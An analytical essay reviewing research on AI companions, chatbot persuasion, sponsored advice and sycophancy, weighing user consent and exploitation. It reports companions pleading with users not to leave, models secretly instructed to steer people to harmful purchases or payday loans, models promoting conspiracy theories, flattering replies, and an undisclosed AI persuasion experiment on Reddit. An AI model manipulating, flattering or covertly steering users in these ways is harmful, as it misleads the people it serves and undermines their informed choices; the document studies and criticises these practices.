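The evidence supports parts of this argument. The farewell study found apps that make leaving harder, and Replika's users learned how one-sided the control was. The third claim has much weaker support, because Zhang and colleagues found only small associations and Kirk and colleagues found no effect of warmth on loneliness or social connection. The business argument is also too simple, because under a flat monthly fee longer conversations raise revenue only if they delay cancellation. Muldoon and Parke say that the dynamic doesn't affect every user, and their argument is more convincing as a warning about incentives than as a judgment of every companion.

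*Harmful Traits of AI Companions* analyses four traits in detail: relationships with no natural end, the risk that a company will discontinue the product, anxious or jealous behaviour, and a tendency to make users feel protective. It covers fourteen others more briefly and offers its causal claims as hypotheses to test. It counts a companion as harmful if the user is worse off than they would be without it or with a more responsibly designed one. On the second comparison, a companion can harm someone it has helped, much as an unfair price can wrong someone who gains from the deal. The approach also suggests remedies, such as giving the relationship a natural end. Some Tamagotchis, the virtual pets of the 1990s, grew up, found a partner and moved away, which gave their owners a happy ending instead of a death.

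Defenders of companions can reply that adults are entitled to decide what comforts them. Shevlin's *All too human?* offers some support for this. He notes that companions give isolated people a form of company they might not get otherwise, and that people often enjoy make-believe without taking it literally. Someone who treats a companion like a video game character doesn't really believe that it missed them, even if it says so. But Shevlin thinks many users' feelings go beyond make-believe, and he doesn't claim that autonomy should always outweigh well-being.

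In *We need to prepare for ‘addictive intelligence’*, Pataranutaporn and Mahari question whether users can meaningfully consent when AI is so alluring and when, for many, the alternative is "nothing at all". A lack of alternatives can't by itself invalidate consent, or nobody could consent to urgent surgery. It would also be perverse to tell the loneliest people that they alone may not choose a companion. But their lack of alternatives gives the provider more power over them, so how the provider uses that power matters more.

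### Warmth, pleading and paid affection

The first case is a companion that is affectionate but lets its users leave. When the teacher says good night, it says good night back. She pays the same $12 as everyone else and can take her chat history to another service. The provider profits from her attachment, much as a café profits from regulars who are fond of its staff. But the provider doesn't use her attachment to pressure her or charge her more, so there is little reason to call this exploitation. Her consent would be in doubt if the provider had misled her, for example by advertising a lasting cure for loneliness when its own tests showed only brief relief. If the provider was honest about this, she can reasonably choose comfort that does nothing for her long-term health, as people do with novels and television.

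A companion that pleads with users to stay is much harder to defend. Respect for users' choices counts against it, because they have already chosen to leave. A chatbot's claim that it needs them is almost certainly false, and a hint that it has more to say gives them no reason to stay except the curiosity it has just aroused. Their consent to the subscription may still be valid, since the pleading may not have influenced it, but the provider can't treat the extra minutes as proof that they wanted to stay. Users who knowingly pick a possessive character are an exception, provided that the character stops pleading when they really mean to go.

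Whether the pleading is exploitation as well as manipulation depends on whether the provider gains from it. Muldoon and Parke cite an investment firm's estimate that companion apps earn about $0.03 per hour of use, which could rise fivefold, to $0.15, with advertising. At that higher rate, 80 extra seconds would be worth about a third of a cent. A service that gained this from ten million goodbyes a day would make roughly $12 million a year, though no user would lose enough to complain about. Pleading is more serious when someone tries to cancel, because it could cost them months of fees.

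Charging for affection isn't always exploitative. Replika charged $19.99 a month, or $299.99 for life, for features that included making the companion a partner or spouse, according to De Freitas and colleagues. Bhat describes CarynAI, a chatbot modelled on the influencer Caryn Marjorie, which cost $1 a minute. Half an hour every evening would come to $900 in a 30-day month. Paying that may be unwise, but someone who sees the price before becoming attached can turn it down without losing much.

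Charging for affection that someone already relies on is different. Muldoon and Parke report that some companions sent users unrequested voice messages, described them as intimate, and charged the users to listen. A harsher version would be a companion that turned cold after a year and became loving again for an extra $38 a month. Judging by the reaction to Replika's change in 2023, many attached users would pay. Better disclosure wouldn't protect them, because they would already understand the price, just as the infatuated solicitor in *Louth v Diprose* understood what it meant to give away a house. The provider would be charging users to relieve distress it had caused, which is exploitative on almost any theory. If it also gave them no notice and no time to adjust, their consent would probably be invalid too.

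Exploitation of attachment will often be subtle. One check is whether attached users pay more than newcomers for the same service, since the extra charge probably reflects their fear of losing it. That check would miss a provider that gave everyone a cheap first year and then raised the price for all of them. In that case, it is better to compare the later price with what users would have agreed to at the start if they had known about the increase and how attached they were likely to become.

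## Does AI persuasion inform users' judgement or bypass it?

A companion that pleads with its user gives them no good reason to stay. A chatbot can also change someone's mind by argument, which seems much less objectionable. If the retired teacher buys a yearly plan because the chatbot correctly explained that it would save her money, her consent is as good as any customer's. Experiments suggest that chatbots change opinions mainly by giving people information. But that information can be false, and people are bad at telling when it is.

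### How far one conversation moves people

*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) reports the largest study so far, with 76,977 adults in the UK. Participants rated their agreement with a political position from 0 to 100, discussed it with one of 19 language models, and then rated their agreement again. The researchers had told the models to argue for a set position on one of 707 issues. The conversations lasted nine minutes on average.

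Participants moved an average of 9.4 points further towards the model's position than people who had no such conversation. The researchers estimated that the most persuasive combination of model, training and instructions would move people by 15.9 points, or 26.5 points if they initially disagreed. Talking to a model was also 41% to 52% more persuasive than reading a 200-word message from the same model.

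The researchers compared eight strategies. Telling the model to use facts and evidence worked best. It moved people 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 for a plain instruction to be as persuasive as possible. Appeals to people's moral values did worse than the plain instruction. Across the strategies, each additional checkable claim was associated with about 0.3 points more persuasion.

Information about the user added little. Giving models people's earlier opinions, or training them on demographic data, increased the effect by only 0.43 points on average. *On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4* (Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues, 2025), a smaller study, had seemed to show a larger benefit. In it, 900 people debated either GPT-4 or another person, and their opponent sometimes knew six facts about them, such as their age and politics. When GPT-4 had these facts, the odds that people ended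 up closer to their opponent's view were 81% higher than in debates with humans who didn't have them. Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues (2026), in *Author Correction*, withdrew the paper's claim that GPT-4 did significantly better with the facts than without them, because of a calculation error.

In these experiments, the chatbots persuaded people mostly through what they said about the subject. That is somewhat reassuring for anyone who fears that AI will find each person's psychological weak spot. But six facts and a short statement of opinion are much less information than the widower's chatbot has about him, and nobody in these studies had talked to the same system for months.

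### Champion debaters against AI

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared AI models with 56 elite debaters, including four world champions. The debaters helped choose the issues, did about eight hours of paid research and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. They moved people by 8.3 points, and the AI models moved people 4.6 points more than the debaters did.

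The researchers then coached the debaters by letting them practise against the AI and see what it would have said in their place, but this helped only a little. The AI's advantage disappeared when the researchers made it write as slowly and briefly as a human. The debaters had averaged 54 words per reply and taken about 95 seconds to write them, while the AI had produced 294 words almost instantly. The limits cut the AI's checkable claims from about 37 per conversation to about 12.

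The AI seems to have been more persuasive because it said more, not because it had any special insight into people. All the conversations were in writing and between strangers, so the results may not hold when the human persuader is a friend or a family doctor.

### Does it matter whether the arguments are true?

If people changed their minds by weighing evidence, true positions should have a clear advantage. In the large 2025 study, 81% of the models' claims were accurate, but the most persuasive models and instructions tended to produce less accurate claims. When the researchers told the March 2025 version of GPT-4o to use facts and evidence, its share of accurate claims fell from 78% to 62%. The errors seem to have been a by-product of making so many claims, because telling a model to invent information didn't make it more persuasive.

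Conspiracy theories allow a more direct test. In 2024, researchers found that talking to a chatbot could durably weaken people's belief in such theories. Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026), in *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, repeated that result and tested whether a chatbot could also strengthen belief. They asked 3,996 Americans to name a conspiracy theory they were unsure about, and had a chatbot argue for or against it. A version of GPT-4o without its safeguards lowered belief by 12.1 points when it argued against the theory and raised it by 13.6 when it argued in favour. The ordinary version was about as effective in both directions. One participant's confidence that the government controls people's behaviour with aircraft trails rose from 49% to 99% after the conversation, then fell to 10% after a second chatbot corrected the false claims.

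Participants rated the chatbot that promoted conspiracies as more informative than the one that debunked them. But debunking moved 16% of people by at least 40 points, compared with only 7% for promotion. Debunking also had a much larger effect on what people said they would post publicly.

The clearest advantage for truth came from how the models behaved. When Costello and colleagues told GPT-4o to use only accurate arguments, it raised belief in conspiracies by only 4.6 points but was nearly as good at lowering it as it was without that instruction. Among newer models, GPT-5.2 mostly refused to promote the theories and argued against them, while Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3 Pro and Grok 4 usually promoted them when told to. So whether a conversation leaves people better informed depends heavily on the provider's choices, and less on users' ability to spot a bad argument.

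### Reasoning or deferring?

Conversations with the AI that competed against the debaters lasted a median of 14 minutes, so its 37 claims came about 23 seconds apart. If checking a claim takes two minutes, checking all 37 would take 74 minutes. Participants also had little idea which claims to doubt. In the debater experiments, Hackenburg and colleagues found almost no correlation (0.05) between the share of a persuader's claims that were false and people's sense that the persuader had lied or made things up.

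Most of these people can't have strictly evaluated the evidence. They probably took a long list of apparent facts as a sign that the case was strong. A defender of AI persuasion can reply that patients rely on surgeons in much the same way.

Deferring to a source is reasonable only if people have some reason to think it is reliable. Surgeons are licensed, and hospitals check their work. Many chatbot users have only their own experience to go on, and *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026) found that experience to be a poor guide. Participants answered reasoning questions and then discussed five of them with an adviser. Some talked to a chatbot that always argued for the correct answer, and others to one that always argued for a wrong answer. When participants learned the correct answer after each conversation, they came to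 follow the reliable chatbot 67% of the time and the unreliable one 21%. Without that feedback, the unreliable chatbot persuaded them 48% of the time, compared with 38% for the reliable one.

AI can mislead people even when they have money at stake. Liu, Salvi and colleagues paid people for correct quiz answers and warned them that their partner might be unhelpful (*When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why*, 2025). When Claude 3.5 Sonnet argued for a wrong answer, people chose it 46% of the time, compared with 35% when a paid human argued for it. Some would have chosen it anyway. Claude's influence weakened over the ten questions, which suggests that people can become more cautious.

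Deferring doesn't by itself invalidate consent. If the teacher buys the yearly plan because of a true claim that she never checked, she still knows what she is buying and why. If the claim is false and she wouldn't have bought the plan without it, the provider can't rely on her agreement. But she can't tell these cases apart, and may not find out for months whether the advice was good. The provider can check the claim much more easily, so it shouldn't be able to excuse a false one by saying she could have looked it up.

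### When the AI has a hidden aim

In most of these experiments, people knew they were discussing a disputed topic, but someone who asks for advice may not expect persuasion. In *Human Decision-making is Susceptible to AI-driven Manipulation*, Sabour, Liu and colleagues (2025) gave 233 people imaginary decisions about purchases or personal conflicts. Each decision had one good option and three harmful ones, such as a product that was excessive for the person's needs. Some participants got a neutral assistant, while others got one secretly instructed to steer them towards a harmful option.

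People using the secretly steered assistants switched to a harmful option in about 60% of the financial decisions. The paper gives two figures for the neutral assistant, 28% and 36%, so the hidden aim added between 24 and 34 percentage points. In the personal conflicts, the share rose from 13% to about 42%. Most people still found the steered assistants helpful, including 87% of those who got financial advice from the simpler version. Adding a list of psychological tactics made no clear difference to how often people switched.

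Google DeepMind tested something similar on a much larger scale, with small sums of money at stake. In *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation*, Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues (2026) studied 10,101 people in Britain, the United States and India. They gave the model Gemini 3 Pro a covert goal in conversations about public policy, investments or food supplements. They also told one version to use manipulative tactics, such as appeals to fear and guilt, and told the other not to deceive. A comparison group instead read cards that also favoured one side.

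On public policy, 30% of replies from the version told to manipulate contained manipulative tactics, compared with 9% from the version told not to deceive. Yet the two versions changed people's minds about equally often, and both did so more often than the cards. Both also made people more likely to stake a small bonus on their chosen investment plan. The results for supplements were weaker, and on one measure the version told not to deceive did worse than the cards.

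These findings are a reason not to judge persuasion by its tone alone. A provider could remove every guilt trip from its chatbot and still steer people, because a system with a covert goal can choose which true facts to mention, as with the widower's yearly plan. Even if the provider instructs the chatbot to be polite and avoid falsehoods, users may still not know that its advice is a sales pitch.

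### Do labels and warnings help?

Telling people that a message comes from an AI seems to do little to make it less persuasive. *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects* (2025) reports that written messages shifted people's views by 9.7 points on average, with no significant difference between messages labelled as AI-written, labelled as human-written or left unlabelled. Nearly 95% of those who saw a label believed it. Older results are more mixed. *Persuasion with Large Language Models* (2024), a survey of the field, describes a study in which people were more willing to act on a chatbot's legal advice than on a lawyer's, but only when they didn't know the source.

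*Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (Rauchfleisch and Jungherr, 2026) compared a label with a fuller disclosure by having 1,500 British adults talk to a chatbot that promoted a policy on behalf of a campaign.

| What people saw | Average shift towards the chatbot's position |
|---|---|
| No disclosure | 12.6 points |
| A prominent "AI-generated" label | 13.1 points |
| The same label, plus the chatbot's aim and instructions | 6.3 points |

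The label gave people no new information, since at least 98% in every group knew they had talked to an AI. The fuller disclosure quoted the instructions, including the one to conceal the aim. People who saw it argued back more and wrote slightly more messages than people who saw no disclosure.

About half of the chatbot's influence therefore depended on people not knowing its goal. This fits the earlier calculation about one-sided facts, and it is a good reason to doubt decisions people make without that knowledge. The remaining 6.3 points may reflect the merits of the arguments, or people who knew the goal may still have discounted the arguments too little.

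Disclosing a campaign's aim may also lead people to discount its accurate claims along with the misleading ones, so even an honest health campaign could lose influence. But people who know the aim can at least decide how much weight to give the message. A vague warning may not be enough for this. In a shopping experiment from *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (2026), telling people that the chatbot would promote some products and marking those products "Sponsored" appeared insufficient.

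Labels may matter more before a conversation begins. Disclosure did make the chatbots' sales calls less effective in the 2019 study, perhaps partly because customers could hang up. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr required participants to stay for at least two exchanges, so their experiment couldn't measure how many people would have refused to talk.

### The undisclosed experiment on Reddit

Researchers at the University of Zurich tested AI persuasion on people who didn't know they were in an experiment. On the Reddit forum r/ChangeMyView, users post an opinion, invite others to argue against it, and award a "delta" to any comment that changes their view. From November 2024 to March 2025, the researchers ran accounts that posted AI-written comments without disclosing that AI wrote them. The team's abstract, *Can AI Change Your View?* (2025), describes one version in which a language model inferred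 a user's gender, age, ethnicity, location and politics from their last 100 posts and comments.

AI comments that drew on these traits earned a delta 18% of the time, compared with 17% for AI comments written without them and 3% for ordinary users' comments. The comparison with ordinary users probably overstates the AI's advantage, because many ordinary comments are hasty, while the system wrote 16 drafts each time and posted the one that another model ranked highest. The small difference between the two kinds of AI comment is further evidence that basic personal data adds little persuasive power.

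The accounts posted 1,783 comments, according to The Decoder's *Researchers used AI to manipulate Reddit users, scrapped study after backlash*. Some took on false identities, and Reddit threatened to sue (Live Science's *AI researchers ran a secret experiment on Reddit users*). Retraction Watch's *Experiment using AI-generated posts on Reddit draws fire for ethics concerns* (2025) reported that the university stood by its approval of the study but said the lead researcher had received a warning.

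The case is unusual because these users had asked for persuasion, and few people consent to it so clearly. But they had agreed to hear from other people, on a forum whose rules banned undisclosed AI content. Their consent to being persuaded didn't extend to taking part in research or letting a model profile them from their old posts.

Most chatbot users, by contrast, know they are talking to an AI and have agreed to that. But someone who asks for a summary of a housing policy hasn't agreed to let a campaign change their mind about it. A provider can't treat consent to the conversation as consent to persuasion, any more than the Zurich researchers could treat a request for counterarguments as consent to an experiment.

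The researchers could say that a good argument is equally good whoever writes it. This is true of arguments that stand on their own, but not of comments that rely on the writer's supposed experience. If a comment about teachers' pay raised a point the user had missed, the user's new opinion may be reasonable. Even a user who ended up with a better opinion could complain about the profiling.

### From opinions to costly decisions

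Changing someone's opinion is different from getting them to act. *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues, 2026) reports two experiments with 14,779 British adults in which chatbots asked people to sign real petitions. To sign, people had to enter their name and email address on a separate website. The conversations raised the share who signed by 12.8 percentage points in one experiment and 19.7 in the other.

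Different strategies worked best for changing opinions and for winning signatures. Arguing with facts about the issue was among the best of eight strategies for changing opinions but the worst for winning signatures, raising the share of people who signed by 16.2 points. A mixture of all the tactics, including emotional appeals and thoughts of future regret, raised it by 23.7 points. The extra signatures came mainly from people who already supported the cause, which makes the result less worrying for consent, since these people were acting on views they already held. But it also means that evidence about how chatbots change beliefs may be of little use in predicting how they would sell a subscription.

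AI is also good at raising small donations. Participants in one of the expert-persuader experiments could give some of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Professional fundraisers increased the average gift by about 7 pence, while Claude Opus 4.6 increased it by about 21 pence.

| Experiment | What people changed or did | What they had at stake |
|---|---|---|
| Hackenburg and colleagues, political issues | Agreement with a position | Nothing |
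| Costello and colleagues | Belief in a conspiracy theory | Nothing |
| Sabour and colleagues | Imaginary purchases and conflicts | Nothing |
| Liu and colleagues | Quiz answers | A reward for accuracy |
| Akbulut and colleagues | Investing, donating or spending a bonus | A few dollars at most |
| Hackenburg and colleagues, petitions | Signing and donating | Name, email address and part of a bonus |
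| Hackenburg and colleagues, fundraising | Donating | Up to £1 |

None of these decisions had high stakes, and it would be unethical to trick people into ones that did. The widower would probably think harder about $9,000 than about £1. But he has trusted his chatbot for months, while the participants had just started using theirs. We therefore can't tell from these experiments whether it would be easier or harder to persuade someone to make a large purchase.

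The effects also fade. In the 2025 study, 36% to 42% of GPT-4o's influence remained after a month. When researchers followed up with participants in the debater and canvasser experiments five to ten months later, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. The effect on donations was undetectable after about four and a half months. This is reassuring for opinions, which people can easily change again, but a purchase outlasts the belief that led to it. If the widower buys a lifetime plan within an hour of a persuasive conversation, by the following month he may be paying for something he would no longer choose. His agreement that night is therefore much weaker evidence of what he wants than the same agreement a few weeks later.

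## Can users rely on AI advice when the provider has interests of its own?

People who argue about politics with a chatbot usually have their own views to defend. But someone who asks whether a mole looks dangerous, or whether a pension is any good, asks because they can't work it out alone, so they often can't tell whether the answer is right.

Experience doesn't help users much either. A diner can judge a restaurant recommendation by the end of the evening, but someone who buys a recommended pension may not find out for thirty years whether the advice was good, and even then won't know how the alternatives would have turned out. In the experiment by Jones and colleagues, people became much warier of an unreliable chatbot when they learned the correct answers, but people seldom learn the correct answers when they take real advice.

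Advice is the hardest case for informed consent. An honest surgeon can make up for a patient's ignorance by explaining the options, but a chatbot's explanation may come from a company that profits from one of them. Even without a sponsor, advice can fail users by telling them what they want to hear or encouraging them to stop deciding for themselves.

### Advertising in chatbots

OpenAI launched ads in ChatGPT in February 2026. By the end of August, they were earning $1 billion a year at their current rate, according to OpenAI's *A milestone in expanding access to AI* (2026). That is less than $1 a year for each of its billion or more weekly users. In October, OpenAI reported ads in 89 countries and over 100,000 advertisers to date (*ChatGPT Ads expands to 26 new countries*).

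Providers have made different choices about advertising. *Generative AI Advertising as a Problem of Trustworthy Commercial Intervention* (2026) reports that ChatGPT's ads may appear below replies to eligible users of its Free and Go plans. Google shows ads above and below AI Overviews, the AI-written summaries in its search results, and in some countries within them. Anthropic has promised to keep ads out of conversations with its chatbot, Claude, and not to let advertisers influence the replies. *Monetizing Intelligence* (2026) notes that people who dislike ads in ChatGPT could pay for a higher plan or accept fewer free messages a day.

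OpenAI says that it labels its ads, that they don't influence ChatGPT's answers, and that its safeguards help keep them out of emotionally vulnerable conversations (*OpenAI Launches Visual Ads in ChatGPT*, 2026). But the ads depend on what users write. In *OpenAI Details How ChatGPT's LLM Ad Stack Selects And Serves Ads*, Osmundson (2026) describes a language model that infers what a user wants from several messages, after which advertisers compete in an auction for the ad space.

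A labelled ad below an honest answer doesn't change the advice, just as a newspaper can carry car ads and still review cars fairly. But newspaper readers can compare a review with others, while a chatbot user usually sees one answer, written for them alone, and has to trust the provider that no sponsor affected it.

### When the sponsor gets into the answer

In *Ads in AI Chatbots?*, Wu, Liu and colleagues (2026) examined how 23 models handle conflicts between a user's interests and a sponsor's. In one test, set on a travel site with airline sponsors, most models recommended a sponsored flight that cost about twice as much as the alternative.

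*Just Ask for a Table* (Maier, Sopa and colleagues, 2026) repeated the tests on ten openly available models and two older OpenAI models. The sponsored flight cost $1,200 to $1,500, while a flight on a comparable schedule cost $500 to $700. The ten open models recommended the sponsored flight 47% of the time on average, with individual models between 17% and 81%. The researchers also told the models to promote payday lenders, then had a simulated user describe money troubles. The open models promoted the lenders in 96% of trials, and GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o did so in all 200 of their trials.

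Users can easily defend against the flight recommendations by asking for a neutral comparison table first. When their message did this, the open models recommended the sponsored flight only 1% of the time. But people have to suspect a problem before they think to ask, and Maier and colleagues don't expect such prompts to solve the problem of harmful products like payday loans.

Those tests had no human customers. *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, the shopping study in which labels did little, had 2,012 regular readers of e-books choose one to keep from a catalogue of about 5,500. The researchers secretly designated a random fifth of the books as sponsored. Some participants used an ordinary search engine and others talked to one of five leading models. The last column below shows, on average, what share of the books a participant named as promoted were actually sponsored.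 Participants who noticed no bias count as zero.

| How the system promoted sponsored books | People who chose one | Accuracy in naming promoted books |
|---|---|---|
| Search engine that listed them near the top | 22.4% | 2.9% |
| Chatbot that showed them first but described them neutrally | 26.8% | 3.6% |
| Chatbot told to persuade | 61.2% | 17.9% |
| The same, with a warning and "Sponsored" labels | 55.5% | 35.1% |
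| Chatbot told to persuade without being noticed | 40.7% | 9.5% |

Chance alone would have produced about 20% in the middle column, so the conversation made little difference until the researchers told the model to sell. Even then, only 22% of people reported any bias. When people chose a sponsored book, the model had tended to undersell the others by adding caveats or describing them flatly. This is hard to notice because a cautious remark about a rival product looks like good advice.

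People didn't seem to regret the books they chose. When offered $1 in place of the book, those whom the chatbot had persuaded kept it about as often as everyone else. After the researchers revealed which books were sponsored, the share who kept theirs fell by only about five percentage points. This is a fair defence of sponsored advice about novels, because all the books came from lists of readers' favourites and whether someone enjoys a novel is largely for them to judge. The defence doesn't extend to an overpriced flight or a payday loan, which is worse for the customer even if they are pleased with it.

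*The Fake Friend Dilemma* (Erickson, 2026) describes the wider problem of users trusting an AI agent that appears supportive but pursues goals at odds with their own. Erickson lists covert advertising, political propaganda, behavioural nudging and surveillance among the possible harms. Good advice can make biased advice more dangerous because it earns the user's trust. If a chatbot has helped the widower with forty small problems, he has good reason to trust it on the forty-first, which may be the only one where a sponsor is paying. If he stops trusting it altogether, he loses its help with problems like the first forty.

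### Advice that flatters

AI advice can also fail users when no advertiser is involved. Training AI systems on users' approval encourages sycophancy, the tendency to agree with or flatter users even when this makes the advice less accurate or harms their interests.

*Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) compared 11 models with human advisers and found that the models endorsed users' actions 49% more often. The researchers also gave the models 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a quarrel and ask whether they were in the wrong. Forum members had judged the writer to be in the wrong in every case, but the models sided with the writer 51% of the time.

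The researchers then tested how such replies affect people. In two experiments, 1,605 people imagined being the person in the wrong in one of these quarrels and read a reply that either approved or disapproved of what they had done. In a third, 800 people discussed a real conflict from their own lives with a chatbot for eight turns. In all three, those who received approval became surer that they were right and less willing to apologise or make amends. In the live conversations, their belief that they were right was 25% higher than in the other group, and their willingness to repair the relationship was 10% lower. When people wrote to the other person in the quarrel, 75% of those who had received disapproval apologised or admitted fault, compared with 50% of those who had received approval.

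People also rated the flattering chatbot's replies as better, trusted it more and were 13% more likely to say they would return. Many called it "objective" or "fair". In one experiment, half the participants believed a human had written the reply and half believed an AI had. Those who believed it came from an AI trusted it less, but its approval influenced them just as much.

These experiments compared an approving chatbot with a critical one, with no neutral version, so part of the difference may come from the critical chatbot persuading people to back down. In the live conversations, nobody had established who was at fault, and some of the participants may have been right. The results are strongest for the imagined quarrels, where other people had already judged who was at fault.

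Suppose the retired teacher asks her companion chatbot whether she was right to stop speaking to her sister, and it says she was protecting herself. She likes the answer and gives it a thumbs-up. She agreed to the conversation, but she asked for an outside view of the quarrel and mostly got her own view back. If her sister had described the quarrel from her side, the chatbot might well have supported her too. Knowing that would make its approval nearly worthless to the teacher, so her thumbs-up is poor evidence that she would accept flattery if she recognised it.

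A user can knowingly choose flattery, as when someone who has had a terrible day asks for encouragement. Flattery becomes a problem for consent when users mistake it for advice. It begins to look exploitative when a provider knows that it misleads people and keeps it because it makes them use the product more.

### Letting the chatbot decide

The third way advice can fail people depends less on any one answer, because people may ask a chatbot what to do so often that they stop making up their own minds. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) looked for this in 1.5 million conversations with Claude from one week in December 2025. The two lead authors worked at Anthropic, which makes Claude. To protect users' privacy, Claude models read and classified the conversations. In a validation test, more than 95% of the main model's ratings were within one step of a human's on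 a four-step scale.

The researchers looked for conversations that could distort someone's beliefs about reality, replace their moral judgement with the chatbot's, or lead them to hand over to it actions that ought to reflect their own values. They call these potential disempowerment.

| What the researchers looked for | How often they found it |
|---|---|
| Severe potential to distort beliefs about reality | 0.076%, or about 1 in 1,300 conversations |
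| Signs that a user had actually adopted a distorted belief | 0.048%, or about 1 in 2,100 |
| Signs that a user had acted against their own values | 0.018%, or about 1 in 5,600 |
| Moderate or severe potential of any kind, in conversations about relationships and lifestyle | About 8% |
| The same, in conversations about software development | Below 1% |

Severe cases are rare, but if a service had 100 million conversations a day, about 76,000 of them would have severe potential to distort beliefs. The rates are much higher for the personal questions on which people most want advice. Some users asked for romantic messages word for word, including when to send them. Others asked whether to shower or eat first. A few sent messages the chatbot had written and regretted it, saying things like "it wasn't me".

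In a separate set of conversations that users had rated, those with moderate or severe potential for disempowerment got a higher share of thumbs-up than average, as did those in which people had apparently come to believe something false. Ratings were below average only where people had acted against their values or judgement, often because they already regretted it. A company that relied on ratings would therefore hear about some of the regrets but hardly any of the false beliefs.

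These figures are limited because the researchers saw only single conversations. They usually couldn't tell whether someone followed the advice, and they missed anyone who regretted it later without telling the chatbot. In the rated conversations, potential disempowerment became more common between late 2024 and late 2025, but this may partly reflect changes in who leaves ratings. The study also can't show that relying on a chatbot weakens people's judgement over time.

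Sharma and colleagues accept that deferring to others can be perfectly reasonable. People hand their taxes to accountants and their holidays to travel agents. But an accountant's client has decided what to hand over and can take it back, while a user who drifts from asking about one text message to asking about every text message may never have made that decision. Their consent to each answer can be valid even though they never agreed to the arrangement as a whole. They are also the person best placed to object to it, but they have stopped relying on their own judgement.

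### Does it help to disclose the conflict?

Disclosing a conflict of interest, the usual remedy, can make advice worse, as Daylian Cain, George Loewenstein and Don Moore showed in 2005. In their experiment, people who saw jars of coins only briefly and from a distance estimated the coins' value with help from advisers who had examined the jars closely. Some advisers earned more when the estimates were too high. When this incentive was disclosed, they inflated their suggestions by about $4 more than when it was kept secret. The estimators discounted the suggestions by less than $3 more, so their estimates ended up further from the truth.

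Cain, Loewenstein and Moore offered two explanations. Advisers may feel free to exaggerate once they have given fair warning, and they may exaggerate to make up for how much they expect people to discount their advice.

Later experiments had mixed results. Cain and colleagues found the effect again in 2011. In 2013, Sunita Sah, Loewenstein and Cain found that disclosure can also put pressure on the person being advised, because rejecting the advice implies that the adviser is corrupt. The pressure eased when people could decide in private. But an experiment by Huseyn Ismayilov and Jan Potters, also in 2013, found that disclosure neither hurt nor helped. In 2014, Sah and Loewenstein let advisers choose whether to have a conflict of interest, and those who would have to disclose it tended to avoid it. So disclosure seems to help more by leading advisers to avoid conflicts than by warning their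 clients.

The warning seems just as weak with AI advisers, but there is less sign that it makes the advice worse. In the book experiment, participants chose sponsored books slightly less often when they saw the label and warning, but the difference could be due to chance. The models used almost the same sales tactics either way, so unlike the human advisers, they didn't exaggerate more when there was a warning. But they sometimes presented a book's sponsorship as a sign of its quality, which turns the warning into another sales point. A general disclaimer may achieve even less. In *The Transparency Trap* (2026), participants rated their trust in passages of advice at 3.94 out of 5 on average, and found them broadly credible whichever disclaimer they saw.

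Cain's first explanation could still apply to the employees who decide what a chatbot promotes. A product manager may feel entitled to push a sponsor harder once the screen says "Sponsored". But *Monetizing Intelligence* cites an experiment in which disclosing an ad made people trust the AI less because it seemed less neutral. This gives providers a commercial reason to avoid conflicts of interest that they would have to disclose, and to hide any that they wouldn't.

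The content of the disclosure also matters. When Rauchfleisch and Jungherr showed people a campaign chatbot's actual aim and instructions, its influence fell by about half. A customer choosing a fund can do more with "We are paid when you choose this fund, and a similar one costs less" than with "Sponsored", because the longer notice mentions a cheaper alternative as well as the payment.

### Good financial advice with a slight tilt

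Sponsored advice is hardest to object to when it does a lot of good. Suppose a bus driver has $20,000 in savings and can't afford a financial adviser. A free chatbot asks about his debts, checks that he has enough set aside for emergencies, and explains why someone who won't need the money for 20 years might invest it in shares. It then recommends a sponsor's fund that charges 0.6% a year, but doesn't mention an almost identical fund that charges 0.1%.

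Assume that the savings account pays 1% a year and that both funds grow by 5% a year before fees, and ignore tax and inflation. Suppose also that an independent adviser would charge $2,000, which the user would have to pay from the $20,000.

| What the driver does | What he has after 20 years |
|---|---|
| Leaves the money in the savings account | $24,404 |
| Pays the independent adviser and buys the cheaper fund | $46,858 |
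| Buys the sponsor's fund on the chatbot's advice | $47,319 |
| Buys the cheaper fund on free advice with no tilt | $52,064 |

The tilted advice leaves him $22,915 better off than no advice, and slightly better off than honest advice that costs $2,000. If a rule against sponsored recommendations drove the chatbot off the market, he would probably leave his money in the bank and lose far more than the sponsor took from him. Millions of people are in his position, and critics who can afford an adviser should take that seriously. OpenAI makes a similar case for ads in general, which it says help keep a free version of ChatGPT available. *Monetizing Intelligence* gives this some support. It finds that some people on fully ad-funded plans gain compared with a service that offers only subscriptions, while people on other plans lose.

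But this argument supports making advice free, and providers may be able to do that without tilting it. The extra fee costs the driver $4,745 by the end, equivalent to paying about $1,823 on the first day. ChatGPT's labelled ads bring in less than $1 per user a year. A small company that gives only financial advice might need more than that, but it could openly charge him $50 and still leave him thousands of dollars better off.

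Whether the deal is exploitative depends on the standard of fairness, as it did with the teacher's subscription. The driver gets 83% of what he could have gained from investing, so he has no complaint if fairness means dividing the gains equally. He does have a complaint under Wertheimer's test, because well-informed buyers in a competitive market wouldn't pay six times the fee for the same fund.

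The driver's consent is easier to assess if we separate two decisions. The first was to invest in shares. His reasons were true, the chatbot explained them properly, and nothing the provider hid would have changed his decision, so his consent to it is valid. The second was to buy this particular fund, and he would have bought the other one if he had known about it. The provider therefore can't rely on his consent to the extra fee, even if the fund's documents state the fee correctly. The same was true of the one-sided advice about the widower's yearly plan. The natural remedy is to refund the driver's extra fee and leave the rest of his investment alone.

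If the chatbot had told him about both funds and about the sponsor's payment, he could still have validly chosen the sponsor's fund, perhaps to support a service he likes. But few people would pay $1,823 for that. If the provider's income depends on customers not knowing about the cheaper fund, that is a good sign that the price is unfair.

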